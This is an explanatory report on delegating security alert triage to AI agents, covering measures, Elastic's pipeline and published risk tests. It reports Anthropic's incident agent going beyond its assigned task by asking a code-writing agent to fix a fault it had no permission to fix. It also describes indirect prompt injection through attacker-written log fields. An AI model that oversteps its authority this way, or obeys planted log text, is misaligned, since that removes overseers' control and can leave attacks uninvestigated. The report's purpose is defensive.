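# Which security alert-triage tasks to delegate to AI agents first

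## Alert triage and what an agent would take over

Alert triage is the first examination of a security alert, a notice that some recorded activity on a computer system may be an attack. An organisation's security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches its systems for attacks and responds to them, either closes each alert as needing no action or escalates it, passing it to someone for fuller investigation. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, there are often more than the team can read, and the checks repeat from one alert to the next. This is why organisations are interested in giving some of the work to AI agents, and the question is which parts to give them first.

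### One sign-in, from rule to decision

An employee of a company in Leeds might open her Microsoft 365 account from Lisbon, where she has never signed in before. Microsoft's service would log the account, time, network address and application. The company would copy that entry, along with logs from its laptops, firewalls and servers, into a security information and event management system (SIEM), which stores logs in searchable form and runs detection rules on them. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, notes in *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) that without a SIEM these records would be scattered across the network.

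A detection rule is a stored query that runs on a schedule. *M365 Identity Login from Atypical Region* (2024), from the SIEM vendor Elastic, matches any sign-in from a combination of country and region that is new for that user. An earlier version, *M365 Identity Login from Atypical Travel Location*, ran every five minutes over the last fifteen minutes of logs and gave each match medium severity. *New Country* (Morowczynski and Lee, 2023) is a similar rule in Sigma, an open format that teams can translate for different SIEMs. Elastic's rule matches only successful sign-ins, so if the person in Lisbon is a thief with a stolen password, the thief is already inside the account when the alert appears.

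The alert joins a queue, and a first-line analyst (called "tier-1" in many SOCs) picks it up. Elastic suggests checking where the user has signed in from before, which internet provider owns the address, and whether the application and browser are the usual ones. It also suggests asking the user whether she was travelling or using a VPN, which routes traffic through another place and can make someone in Leeds appear to be in Lisbon. Adding such facts to an alert is called enrichment.

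If the calendar shows a conference in Lisbon and the laptop is her own, the analyst closes the alert. If she answers that she is at her desk in Leeds with no VPN running, the analyst escalates it, and a more experienced colleague may disable the account. This is containment, which means stopping a suspected attack by changing a system. An escalated alert gets a second review, but a closed one may get none, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, and an attack behind it can continue undetected.

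### When the rule is right and the activity is harmless

*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) defines triage as deciding whether an alert is justified or a false positive. But "false positive" can cover two different situations. If the employee never left Leeds and the database that maps network addresses to countries was wrong, the rule fired in error, since no foreign sign-in took place. In the conference case, the rule worked as intended by flagging a sign-in from a new country, but the sign-in was innocent.

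Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, who used "false alarm" for an alert with no real security event behind it and "benign trigger" for one that correctly matches legitimate activity. The interviewees attributed most of their so-called false positives to benign triggers.

Yang, Chen and colleagues later measured this in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, using 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre in Illinois. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts, and at least 27% came from failed attacks. Only 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. Unlike an ordinary company, the centre keeps part of its network open to outside researchers, and Yang and colleagues do not expect the proportions to hold elsewhere.

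A team can stop a false alarm from recurring by correcting the rule or the address data. Changing the rule to stop a benign trigger would also suppress the alert when a thief signs in from Lisbon next month. The employee's sign-in and the thief's produce the same alert, so somebody has to check local context every time, such as a travel booking, a list of the company's VPN addresses or the employee's own answer. An agent without access to that information is guessing, however capable its model is.

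Products also classify harmless alerts differently. Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, has separate closing reasons for "benign positive – suspicious but expected" and "false positive – incorrect alert logic". For Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft tells users to classify an accurate but unimportant alert as a true positive and then suppress it. The same kind of harmless event can therefore count as a true positive in Defender for Endpoint but not in Sentinel, so a quoted false-positive rate means little unless the reader knows which convention produced it.

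### Scripts, assistants and agents

Automated triage is older than language models. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform carries out what ASD's ACSC calls predefined playbooks, which set some of the actions to take when a given event occurs. Security staff also use "playbook" for a written procedure that people follow. An automated playbook for the Lisbon sign-in might compare the address with the company's VPN list, query the travel system, message the employee and close the alert if she confirms the trip. Every such alert goes through the same steps. The address comparison is a deterministic check, a fixed query that always gives the same result on the same data. If the travel system is down and the employee does not reply, the script does what its author planned for that case, or stops if there is no plan.

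An assistant is a language model that answers an analyst's questions. The analyst might ask it to summarise a month of the account's activity, or to write a search in the SIEM's query language. The analyst still chooses each question and decides what the answers mean.

In an agent, the model makes those choices. It looks up the Lisbon address in the alert and finds that it belongs to a hosting company, rather than to a hotel or mobile network as one would expect. Because of that result, it searches the mailbox for new forwarding rules, finds one, and then looks for other accounts with activity from the same address. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. Tsegai and colleagues use this difference to distinguish agents from older systems, which may weigh a great deal of context but process it by a fixed procedure and do not choose what else to gather when the evidence falls short. An agent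 can follow a lead that no script-writer foresaw, but it also chooses when to stop looking, and two runs on the same alert may take different routes. Partly for such reasons, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by ASD's ACSC with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises considering other, possibly less risky, solutions for repetitive tasks.

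What software is permitted to do doesn't depend on how it chooses its steps. An agent that plans its own searches may be permitted only to write a recommendation, while a ten-line script may be permitted to disable accounts. A team that says "We use an agent for triage" has therefore left out the important part, which is whether the agent gathers facts, proposes a verdict, closes the alert or acts on the account.

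### Two errors and four measures

Triage can go wrong by closing the alert for a real attack or by escalating a harmless one. Security staff call the first error a false negative, but they also use the term for an attack that raises no alert, as ASD's ACSC does. Yang and colleagues examined 11 successful attacks from the period of their alert data and found that the network alerts could not have detected four of them. Better triage would not help with those four, because it only applies to attacks that a rule has detected.

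The main difference between the two errors is that nobody may notice when an attack alert is wrongly closed. An analyst who receives a harmless alert spends time investigating it, but discovers the mistake by doing so.

But needless escalations also do harm. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that before the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target, a newly installed tool detected the malware. The company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to its SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that Minneapolis may have been sceptical of the alarm. They can't show that earlier false alarms were the cause, but the case shows that a correct escalation helps only if the team receiving it gives it enough attention.

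Four measures describe how a triage process, human or automated, trades one error against the other. The counts below are invented.

| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack alerts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless alerts | 84 | 896 | 980 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- Miss rate = attack alerts closed ÷ all attack alerts = 4 ÷ 20 = 20%
- Precision = attack alerts escalated ÷ all alerts escalated = 16 ÷ 100 = 16%
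- Analyst load = alerts escalated ÷ all alerts = 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10%
- Harmless share of closed alerts = harmless alerts closed ÷ all alerts closed = 896 ÷ 900 = 99.6%

A seller could truthfully advertise the last figure as "99.6% of closures correct" even though the process misses one attack alert in five. The figure is high mainly because attacks are rare. If software closed all 1,000 alerts unread, 98% of its closures would be correct, and at the Illinois centre, counting only successful attacks, the figure would be 99.99%. Escalating every alert would cut the miss rate to zero but leave analysts with the same queue, so the miss rate and the analyst load need to be read together. A low miss rate can't be assumed, because in tests by Tsegai and colleagues, five common agent designs each missed at least 40% of attack alerts.

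The measures also differ in how easily a team can obtain them. Ordinary work provides precision and analyst load, because people examine every alert that reaches them. The other two depend on the number of attacks among the closed alerts, 4 in the table, which a team can learn only by re-examining those alerts. A reviewer who re-examined a random 100 of the 900 closed alerts would still miss all four attacks about 62% of the time.

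Before counting alerts, a team needs to decide whether a failed attack belongs in the top row and what unit to count. The first choice would move more than a quarter of all alerts at the Illinois centre. The unit matters because one attack can set off many alerts. In November 2021 an intruder took over a database server at the centre and used it to attack outside machines, and a single phase of that activity set off 1,069 alerts of one kind. Escalating any one of them might have been enough to expose the intrusion. An agent could close most of the alerts from such an attack and still catch it, or close the only alert from a quieter attack and miss it. A miss rate per alert does not distinguish these outcomes.

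### How much work there is, and how much AI already does

The broadest recent data on AI use comes from the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation that surveys SOC staff every year. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, reports answers from 444 people working in monitoring or security operations. Of these, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% within a defined workflow and 43% outside one. The security company Horizon3.ai is named as sponsor in the copy it distributes, while SANS's own page for the survey thanks "sponsors" in the plural. The report gives the respondents' jobs, industries and regions but not how SANS recruited them, so the percentages may not apply to SOCs in general. SANS's page also presents the result as "79% of SOCs", which a count of individuals doesn't quite support.

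The 79% figure covers the use of any AI or machine-learning tool, not just agents that work on alerts. An analyst who pastes a log entry into a chatbot could have answered yes. A year earlier, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found 40% using such tools outside any defined workflow, so informal use hardly changed between the two samples.

The 2026 survey has less data on workload and gives no figure for alerts per day. Endpoint alerts, which come from security software on laptops and servers, trigger a response at 86% of respondents' SOCs, and automated SIEM alerts at 78%. Lack of skilled staff was the most-cited challenge, though only 14% chose it. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, says the 2025 survey found that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with their alerts, but the published text of that survey contains no such finding.

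Daily alert counts come mostly from vendors. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners that ViB ran for Prophet Security, which sells AI triage. The published summary does not explain how ViB chose them. The median organisation received roughly 100 alerts a day, but the mean was close to 1,000 because a few very large organisations raised it. CIO Dive reports a far higher average, 4,330 a day, from a survey of 649 practitioners in North America that the Ponemon Institute ran for Crogl, which sells AI agents. Given the gap between mean and median in Kohgadai's data, neither average is a good guide to how many alerts a typical team receives.

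Both surveys found that many alerts go uninvestigated. Kohgadai's respondents left about 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average, and organisations in the Ponemon survey investigated only 37%. The sponsors have an interest in large numbers, so the size of the backlog is uncertain, but its existence means that the alternative to an agent is a careful analyst for some alerts and no review at all for others. 60% of Kohgadai's respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter. However, an alert that an agent has wrongly closed is harder to spot than an unread one, because it looks like finished work.

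Most organisations that already run AI in their SOCs still leave the final decision to a person. Among the AI users in Kohgadai's survey, 57% require a person to review every verdict before an alert closes. 44% let the AI recommend actions that a person then carries out, and 13% confine it to read-only triage. A further 30% let it carry out low-risk actions by itself, and 13% extend that to medium-risk ones. None allow it full autonomy without supervision.

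## Split the work and use fixed rules where they suffice

Handling an alert is too large a task for a single decision about whether to use an agent. A team can break the work for each alert type into steps and look for the simplest reliable way to do each one, which for many steps doesn't require a language model.

### Six steps and three questions

Suppose a rule raises an alert when one computer on a company's network tries to connect to hundreds of others within a few minutes. Attackers scan networks like this to find machines they can break into, but the company's own vulnerability scanner does the same every Tuesday night. Whoever handles the alert goes through six steps.

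| Step | For a scanning alert | What usually suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Find the computer, its owner and the program that made the connections | Fixed query |
| Compare | Check the computer against the list of approved scanners and their timetable | Fixed query |
| Decide | Close the alert or escalate it, and choose whether to isolate the computer | Fixed rule for a clear match, otherwise judgement |
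| Record | Write the result and the reason on the alert | Script with a template |
| Tell someone | Message the computer's owner or the analyst on duty | Script |
| Act | Cut the computer off from the network | Script, once someone has decided |

The team can then ask three questions, in this order:

1. Can the team prevent the alert by fixing the detection rule?
2. If not, can a fixed query settle the step?
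3. If not, does the step need a model's judgement?

For the Tuesday scans, fixing the rule is enough. An engineer can exclude the scanner's address during its scheduled hours, which eliminates all six steps. Another alert might come from a network engineer's laptop, which no rule should exclude permanently. A query could look for a change ticket (a record of planned work) that lists the laptop and the hour, and close the alert if it finds one. But if the ticket's only description is "checking printers after the office move", someone has to judge whether that explains connections to 400 servers. A model can read the ticket and assess this, which a fixed query can't do, so the step is a candidate for an agent, though the team may still prefer to keep it with a person.

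A team can also drop a single step. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies suggest considering alternatives to agents, including reducing or eliminating low-value processes. For example, if nobody reads a weekly summary of closed scanning alerts, the team can stop producing it.

### Reducing alerts at their source

Noisy rules are a common problem. ASD's ACSC notes that security teams tend to collect too much data, which makes effective rules harder to write, and that a SIEM needs continuous tuning because the network and the threats keep changing. It ranks tuning above automated response, and considers SOAR platforms usually unsuitable for organisations with a new SIEM or an inexperienced security team. The guidance doesn't discuss agents at this point, but an agent that reads alerts from a badly tuned SIEM will receive the same noisy alerts.

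The usual fix is a list of exceptions. Elastic, which considers this workable but not always elegant, gives examples such as "suspicious unless it's a known scanner" or unless a particular software-distribution tool did it. Each new administrative tool may need another exception, and each exception gives attackers another way to avoid an alert. Someone who takes over the vulnerability scanner, for example, can scan the network on a Tuesday night without raising one. An exception limited to the scanner's address, hours and usual targets hides less than one that covers the address alone. Exceptions also work only where the log entry contains the fact that separates harmless activity from suspicious activity, so they can't remove harmless alerts like the one for the Lisbon sign-in.

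The analysts who see noisy alerts often don't write the detection rules. *Automating detection tuning requests with Kibana cases*, a guide by Jewitt, a data engineer at Elastic, explains how to add fields to the case form so that an analyst's request for a rule change goes automatically to the detection engineers. Agents can make such requests too. In one workflow at Elastic, an agent ends each investigation report by suggesting a specific improvement to the rule or stating that the rule performed as intended. An engineer should review these suggestions carefully, because a rule change based on one mistaken verdict would suppress every later alert of that kind.

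### What "deterministic" describes

If a team can write down the whole procedure for a task, it can usually write a script to do it. A task with a set procedure and one right answer is called deterministic. People sometimes say this makes it suitable for an agent, but an agent can vary in how it reaches the answer. For example, a query of the company's inventory for a laptop's registered owner will return the same name every time, provided the inventory has not changed. An agent will usually find the right name too, but it might search the wrong table or take a previous owner's name from an old ticket.

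In *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC*, Jewitt describes an agent for investigating Mac alerts that runs one method "deterministically, every time". Its prompt sets out which tools to use, in what order, and when to stop. Jewitt compared it, on the same four alerts, with a general agent that chose which of its 14 sets of instructions, called skills, to load. The work included tracing process ancestry, which means finding the program that launched the suspicious one, then the program that launched that, and so on.

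| Average over four alerts | Agent with a written method | Agent choosing its skills |
|---|---:|---:|
| Calls to the model | 4 | 12 |
| Tokens (the word fragments a model processes) | 43,333 | 346,767 |
| Model cost | $0.23 | $1.65 |
| Time | 41 seconds | 148 seconds |
| Traced process ancestry | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The general agent skipped the ancestry trace in half of its investigations, although they all needed the same skill. Jewitt attributes this to its unpredictable choice of tools. However, each agent saw each alert only once, so the test didn't measure how much an agent's work varies on the same alert, and differences between the alerts may have contributed. Four successes are also weak evidence of consistency, since an agent that traced ancestry 80% of the time would get four out of four in about 41% of such tests. Jewitt also warns that the sample is small.

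The comparison covered only two agents, but Jewitt's description of the work suggests a script as a third option. He writes that automated triage of Mac alerts always follows the same path: check the alert, trace the ancestry, run two queries, write the verdict. If that is right, a script could do everything up to the verdict. Elastic already does part of this with a script that collects recent process and file events before the Mac agent starts. The model's remaining work is mainly reading, such as judging whether a command line looks like an abused script.

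Giving agents more freedom than they need also costs money. Elastic found that its 14 agents reached correct verdicts but made up to 19 model calls for work that needed 8. It brought the number down to between 7 and 9.

A fixed query can be wrong in the same way every time. If the inventory lists the wrong owner for a laptop, the query will return that name for every alert from it. Such errors are easier to reproduce and correct than an agent's occasional errors, but they affect every matching alert until someone notices.

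### How Elastic's own SOC divides the work

Elastic has described its internal pipeline in unusual detail, so the account is useful as a design. However, its performance figures come from the company that sells the software the pipeline runs on, and the account ends by inviting readers to start a free trial. *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the company was also promoting triage agents under the name AlertZero.

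Elastic began with a single triage agent. It handled workstation alerts well, but logs from online services and alerts based on event counts needed different methods. Elastic replaced it with a fixed workflow that calls several narrow agents. It chose a workflow rather than an agent to coordinate them because it processes tens of thousands of alerts a month, and a workflow is faster, is predictable and uses no tokens itself.

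The work starts when an engineer writes a detection rule and tags it with a category such as "Triage: Workstation" or "Triage: Asset". The tag determines which checks the workflow runs on the rule's alerts, so the person who knows the rule best decides in advance what a harmless match looks like.

For alerts that involve a network address, the workflow then runs up to 16 fixed queries to check whether the address belongs to the company, including one that looks for a recent low-risk sign-in from that address. If any query finds a match, the workflow closes the alert and tags it with the reason. No model has read the alert at this point, and analysts see it only if someone later reviews the closures.

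The workflow then enriches the remaining alerts by querying more than 20 sources. It collects the user's job, location and assigned computers; the past week's sign-in locations and devices; other alerts from the last 72 hours for the same user, computer or address; and the outcomes of similar cases. It puts the results into one note, which all the later agents read instead of repeating the searches.

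The first agent has a small task. It reads the note, can compare the alert with Elastic's published research on attackers, and must begin its answer with a line in a fixed format:

- Verdict: true positive or false positive
- Assessment: malicious, suspicious, unknown or benign
- Confidence: high or low

The workflow closes the alert if that line contains a false-positive verdict with high confidence. The format makes the answer easy for a script to process but doesn't make the judgement behind it more reliable.

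For everything else, the workflow opens a case and calls only the specialist agents that match the alert's source. The eleven specialists cover areas such as Windows computers, Macs, Amazon's cloud and sign-in records. Elastic forbids them to give a verdict, so that one specialist's interpretation doesn't bias the final decision. For example, it instructs the Mac agent to document what happened within 120 seconds, without calling the activity malicious or benign.

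A final reviewer reads the case and writes the report for the analyst, with a verdict in the same format. It can consult Elastic's published research but can't search the company's logs. If the verdict is a high-confidence false positive, the workflow closes the case. For a high-confidence true positive, the workflow can raise the severity and message the analysts.

| Stage | Method | Can its result close an alert? |
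|---|---|---|
| Address and device checks | Fixed queries | Yes, on any match |
| Enrichment | Fixed queries | No |
| First agent | Model | Yes, as a high-confidence false positive |
| Specialists | Models | No |
| Final reviewer | Model | Yes, as a high-confidence false positive |

Barring the reviewer from the logs keeps its report tied to the evidence in the case, but it also prevents the reviewer from filling gaps that a specialist left. If the Mac agent skipped the ancestry trace, the reviewer could only notice that it was missing. The reviewer is also not fully independent, because the case file it reads includes the first agent's assessment.

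The fixed checks need as much scrutiny as the agents. Elastic says the "Workstation" tag means that an alert should be closed if device-management software confirms that the computer belongs to the company. That makes sense for a rule about sign-ins from unfamiliar devices, but it would be a serious mistake for a rule about malware, because an attacker who has taken over a company laptop is also using a company device. Elastic warns that a rule without the correct tag will skip some checks. A missing tag mostly creates extra work for the agents, whereas a wrong tag could close attack alerts without anyone reading them.

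This risk grows with the number of queries that can each close an alert. If each of 16 queries independently had a 1% chance of matching an attack alert by coincidence, at least one would match about 15% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁶). The 1% is invented and real queries overlap, but the calculation shows why a team should test the queries together as well as one by one.

### What Elastic's figures measure

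Elastic estimates that an experienced analyst takes 30 minutes to gather context on a complex alert, and reports that this investigation now takes under 3 minutes. When the first agent closes an alert, the process typically takes less than a minute and uses about 50,000 tokens, compared with 500,000 or more for a general-purpose agent.

Jewitt puts the model cost of investigating a Windows alert at $0.69 with separate agents, against $3.42 with the general agent with 14 skills. At 100 investigations a day, that is about $2,070 a month against $10,260. The lower figure is an estimate based on the sum of the separate agents' median usage, so the average bill could be higher if a few investigations use far more than the median. Nearly all the runs used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and newer models may change both the costs and the results.

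These numbers show that the pipeline is fast and cheap, but Elastic doesn't report its miss rate, the share of real attacks it closes by mistake. The main safeguards Elastic describes are that every automatic closure leaves a searchable reason and that analysts can review any closure. It doesn't report how often analysts do so or what they find.

In another workflow in the same SOC, three agents prepare a summary and an analyst closes the case. Elastic reported in August 2026 that the agents' verdicts matched the analysts' closing reasons 92% of the time, up from about 60%. At 60%, analysts had stopped reading the summaries because checking a wrong one took longer than doing the triage themselves.

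Elastic got this improvement without changing the model. It gave the agents the rule's investigation guide, personnel data such as whether the user was about to leave the company, and analysts' reasons for closing cases on the same rule in the previous 30 days. Scripts fetch all of this, and one agent then looks for patterns in it. Elastic compared results before and after, so other changes may have contributed, but the improvement suggests that better lookups can matter more than a better model.

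The 92% is an agreement rate, which could be high even if the miss rate is also high. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that called all 50 false positives would agree with the analysts 96% of the time but miss both real threats. The analysts' decisions also aren't independent of the agent's, because analysts see its verdict first and can accept it with a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct". The agents treat analysts' past decisions as correct, so if analysts habitually close one kind of attack alert, the agents may learn to do the same, which would raise the agreement rate.

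Musquez, an automation engineer at Elastic, has since written *How Elastic's SOC decided to let AI close 12% of cases on its own*, which breaks accuracy down by the agent's confidence level. This is more informative than a single average, but it still doesn't measure the share of attacks missed.

### When the problem is missing rules

Willem Berroubache, a security architect at Orange, disagrees with the assumption behind Elastic's pipeline that the main difficulty is the number of alerts to investigate. In InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, he argues that triage is rarely the bottleneck in a mature SOC, and that writing detection rules as fast as new attacks appear is harder. An assistant that summarises alerts may save analysts time, but engineers still have to write each rule by hand, and an attack without a rule produces no alert to summarise.

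His team built a system for a 5G network's core, which authenticates phones and routes their traffic. A statistical model scores incoming activity by how unusual it is, and only activity above a threshold reaches the language-model agents. When a triage agent finds a new pattern, another agent drafts a detection rule with test data. A reviewer agent then submits the draft to a fixed policy, which approves it, rejects it or sends it to a person.

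Berroubache reports that the system produced more than 80 rules that nobody would otherwise have written, and cut the human time per rule from about three hours to 15 minutes. Average times to detect and to respond to incidents each fell by about 40%. These results come from the operator's internal benchmark and incident data. He calls the system a production pattern, but in CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (June 2026), he described it as still in active development, with a rollout under way. The number of rules is a poor measure of their quality, which depends on how many attacks they catch and how many false alarms they add.

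The second of these could recreate the triage problem. One of his example messages asks for a rule with a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%. If that means the share of harmless events that the rule flags, a rule that examined 100,000 harmless events a day could produce 500 false alerts daily. By contrast, the filter in front of the agents would stop an attack that looks like ordinary traffic from reaching them, because the system keeps only summary figures for everything below the threshold. The team also retrains the filter every week, so it may pass the same activity to the agents one week and not the next.

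Berroubache himself considers the design wrong for organisations with few enough rules for people to keep up with, and for those without engineers to maintain the reviewer's policy. Many companies fit one of those descriptions, and the surveys in which a large share of alerts went uninvestigated suggest that triage is a bottleneck for many teams. His argument is also mainly about missing rules, while the excess of harmless alerts comes from existing ones, and a team may well have both problems.

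A team can find out which problem is doing more harm by reviewing its recent incidents. For each incident, it can check whether no rule fired, an alert waited too long in the queue, or someone closed the alert by mistake. A triage agent can help with the delays and perhaps with the mistakes. Where no rule fired, the team needs a new rule or a new source of logs.

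## How to judge a task's risk before granting authority

Before a team switches it on, an agent that can close alerts needs much more scrutiny than one that only recommends closing them. Three guides from 2026 propose ways to work out how much scrutiny is needed. Six national cyber agencies wrote one, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell agents, wrote the other two.

### Three published tests

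On 30 April, the American signals-intelligence agency NSA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide it wrote with five other agencies. The agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise classifying each action an agent can take by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, then choosing safeguards to match. A person should approve any action where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

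That last condition is harder to meet than it looks. Elastic's engineers decided that their workflow would close every high-confidence false positive, but the model supplies the confidence rating, so in practice its output determines which alerts a person sees.

The agencies set no threshold for "low-risk", and their position isn't entirely consistent. They recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones, which would be pointless if agents did only low-risk work. A strict ban on sensitive tasks would also exclude most of triage, because alerts contain employees' locations, sign-ins and sometimes their messages. The agencies' conclusion is easier to apply, since it advises starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks, assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly, and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency.

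The British agency NCSC-UK added interim advice in August after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency wants organisations to assess first how much autonomy a system needs and what could go wrong. The agency also warns them not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards.

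Anthropic's test puts more weight on attackers. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, sets out four questions that Anthropic's security team, where Clinton is a deputy head, asks about each proposed agent:

1. What does it read that an attacker could plausibly have written or altered?
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
3. How much damage could it do if it went wrong, in scope and in severity?
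4. Can the organisation see what the agent did, and tell its actions from a user's?

The first question concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in data that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow it as an instruction. The six agencies discuss this danger at length but leave it out of their three-part classification. It matters because an error rate measured on ordinary alerts is a poor guide to how an agent will handle alerts that an attacker has prepared. An agent that errs on one in a thousand ordinary alerts might err on every prepared one.

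Clinton writes that if an agent reads no untrusted content, the risk specific to agents is near zero and the organisation should move quickly. This understates the risk in triage, where an agent can misread an accurate log and close the alert for a real attack. The fourth question has a similar gap, because a SIEM entry showing that the agent closed an alert at 10:03 doesn't show whether the alert came from a real attack.

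OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) distinguishes three aspects of an agent's risk. The agent's reachable surface is everything it can access, change or contact. Its effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible when the security controls are working. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential result it can produce before another independent decision is required.

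OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders, so its reachable surface is broad. If a person must approve each message, the agent can't send one on its own. But it can still read the records, and the data might leak by another route it is permitted to use.

The idea of a completed effect is especially useful for judging the risk of closing alerts. The agent changes only one database field, but no further decision is due after that, so the maximum completed effect is an attack that continues with nobody investigating it. OpenAI also asks which outcomes would be difficult to detect afterward, which is the closest any of the three guides comes to describing a wrongly closed alert.

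### Anthropic's incident-response agent

Clinton describes how Anthropic applied its own test to an agent that helps when something breaks in production, the live systems that customers use. An engineer on call might be woken at 2 a.m., open a channel in the messaging service Slack, bring in the right colleagues and document everything while trying to find the fault. Anthropic built an agent to do much of this, with three permissions:

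- It could read the production logs, which contained no personal information, but not change them.
- It could use Slack to open the incident channel and run the process.
- It could draft a Google document for the review afterwards.

The team judged that the agent read no untrusted content, because its inputs were the company's own logs and internal messages. The agent could create new documents and messages, but couldn't edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems. The worst outcome the team could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted incident channel. Every action was logged to the SIEM, so the team expected to notice any problem within minutes, and it accepted the risk.

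In November 2025, Anthropic switched the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the root cause before the engineer arrived. It found it in a stack trace, the record of which parts of a program were running when it failed. In its logged reasoning, the agent noted that it had finished its assigned task and considered fixing the problem itself.

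The incident agent had no permission to change code, but it messaged another agent on Slack that did and asked it to write a fix. The second agent submitted the fix as a pull request (a proposed code change), which a person reviewed before it went into production. Anthropic's staff later pieced the sequence together from the logs, and Clinton doesn't say how long that took.

Clinton concludes from the case that an organisation should limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on what today's model seems unable to do. Clinton also concludes that such limits can work even when an agent behaves unpredictably, since the new behaviour took place in a channel that people could read and the code still needed a human reviewer. Clinton describes the worst outcome of the new arrangement as an uploaded code change containing a line from the production logs. Anthropic now regularly uses this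 kind of request between agents in incident response.

The six agencies would probably have objected, because they advise preventing an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to higher-risk ones by itself, and they would prohibit agents from delegating work without approval. The disagreement is over whether an agent may do something new as long as it stays within its permissions. The result was harmless here because the second agent's work already needed review. If that agent had been able to restart servers without review, the same Slack message could have led to a change in production.

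The original assessment treated sending a Slack message as a minor action, which was reasonable while only people read the messages. Once an agent that could write code was also reading them, a message could lead to new code. A team assessing an agent therefore needs to list both the tools it can use and the people and systems that will act on its output.

The case also exposes a gap in OpenAI's checklist, which calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment, but not when its model is upgraded. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) would require a team to retest the agent's accuracy, the limits of its authority and its conditions for escalation after every model upgrade.

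### Can outsiders write in an organisation's logs?

The weakest part of Anthropic's assessment is the answer "none" to the question about untrusted content. Clinton reasons that only an insider or someone with a compromised account could plant text in the company's logs or its Slack. But an organisation's logs record what outsiders do, including some text that outsiders supply. A sign-in entry usually includes a description of the browser, which the browser itself provides. When a sign-in fails, the log may keep whatever the person typed as a username.

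*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) also lists web addresses and domain names among the fields an attacker can fill, and concludes that security assistants should treat raw logs as adversarial input. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at the security company Tenable found such a vulnerability in Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which can explain logs to its users. An outsider could send an organisation a request containing malicious text, which the organisation's logs would record and the assistant could later read. Google has since patched the flaw.

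Such logs are untrusted by Clinton's own definition, because an attacker could plausibly write part of them. Anthropic's production logs held no personal information, but that doesn't make them trusted, since planted text need not contain any. The agent may still have been a reasonable risk, but if so, it was because it could do little damage.

The problem is worse in triage than in most other work because an attacker whose actions trigger an alert has often supplied some of the evidence. The risk varies by data field. An outsider can choose the browser description freely but has only limited control over the network address that Microsoft's service records, and normally none over the company's list of employees. Teams can reduce the risk by giving the model free text only where it is needed and by limiting what the agent may do after reading it.

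### Six questions in order

The three tests overlap, and each omits something that matters for triage. A team can combine them into six questions to ask about each task separately.

1. **Can someone check the right answer?** A laptop's registered owner is easy to confirm. Whether a sign-in was innocent may take an hour's investigation to establish.
2. **Who can write the input?** The team should answer for each field the agent reads, including messages from other agents.
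3. **What is the worst completed effect?** This covers everything that can happen before another independent decision, including actions by people or software that rely on the agent's output.
4. **How soon would someone notice an error?** The answer should name the person or check that would notice it.
5. **Can the team undo it?** Restoring a setting may not reverse the consequences.
6. **How many times would the error repeat?** This depends on how often the task runs and how long the error goes unnoticed.

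The first question comes before the others because a team that can't check answers can't estimate an error rate. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also treat verifiability as central to delegation in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper. They argue that someone can delegate a task without having to trust whoever does it if the outcome is easy to verify, but that hard-to-verify tasks require either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight.

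The second question affects how to read the third. If only colleagues can write the input, the worst effect would come from an accident. If outsiders can write some of it, the team should assume that an attacker will try to cause the worst effect.

Analysts can't reverse an error until they notice it. Wrongly closing an alert would look fairly safe on two of the agencies' three measures, because it is unlikely for any given alert and an analyst can reopen the alert with one click. But if the analyst reopens it three weeks later, the attacker has had three weeks inside the network.

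### Answers that should veto delegation

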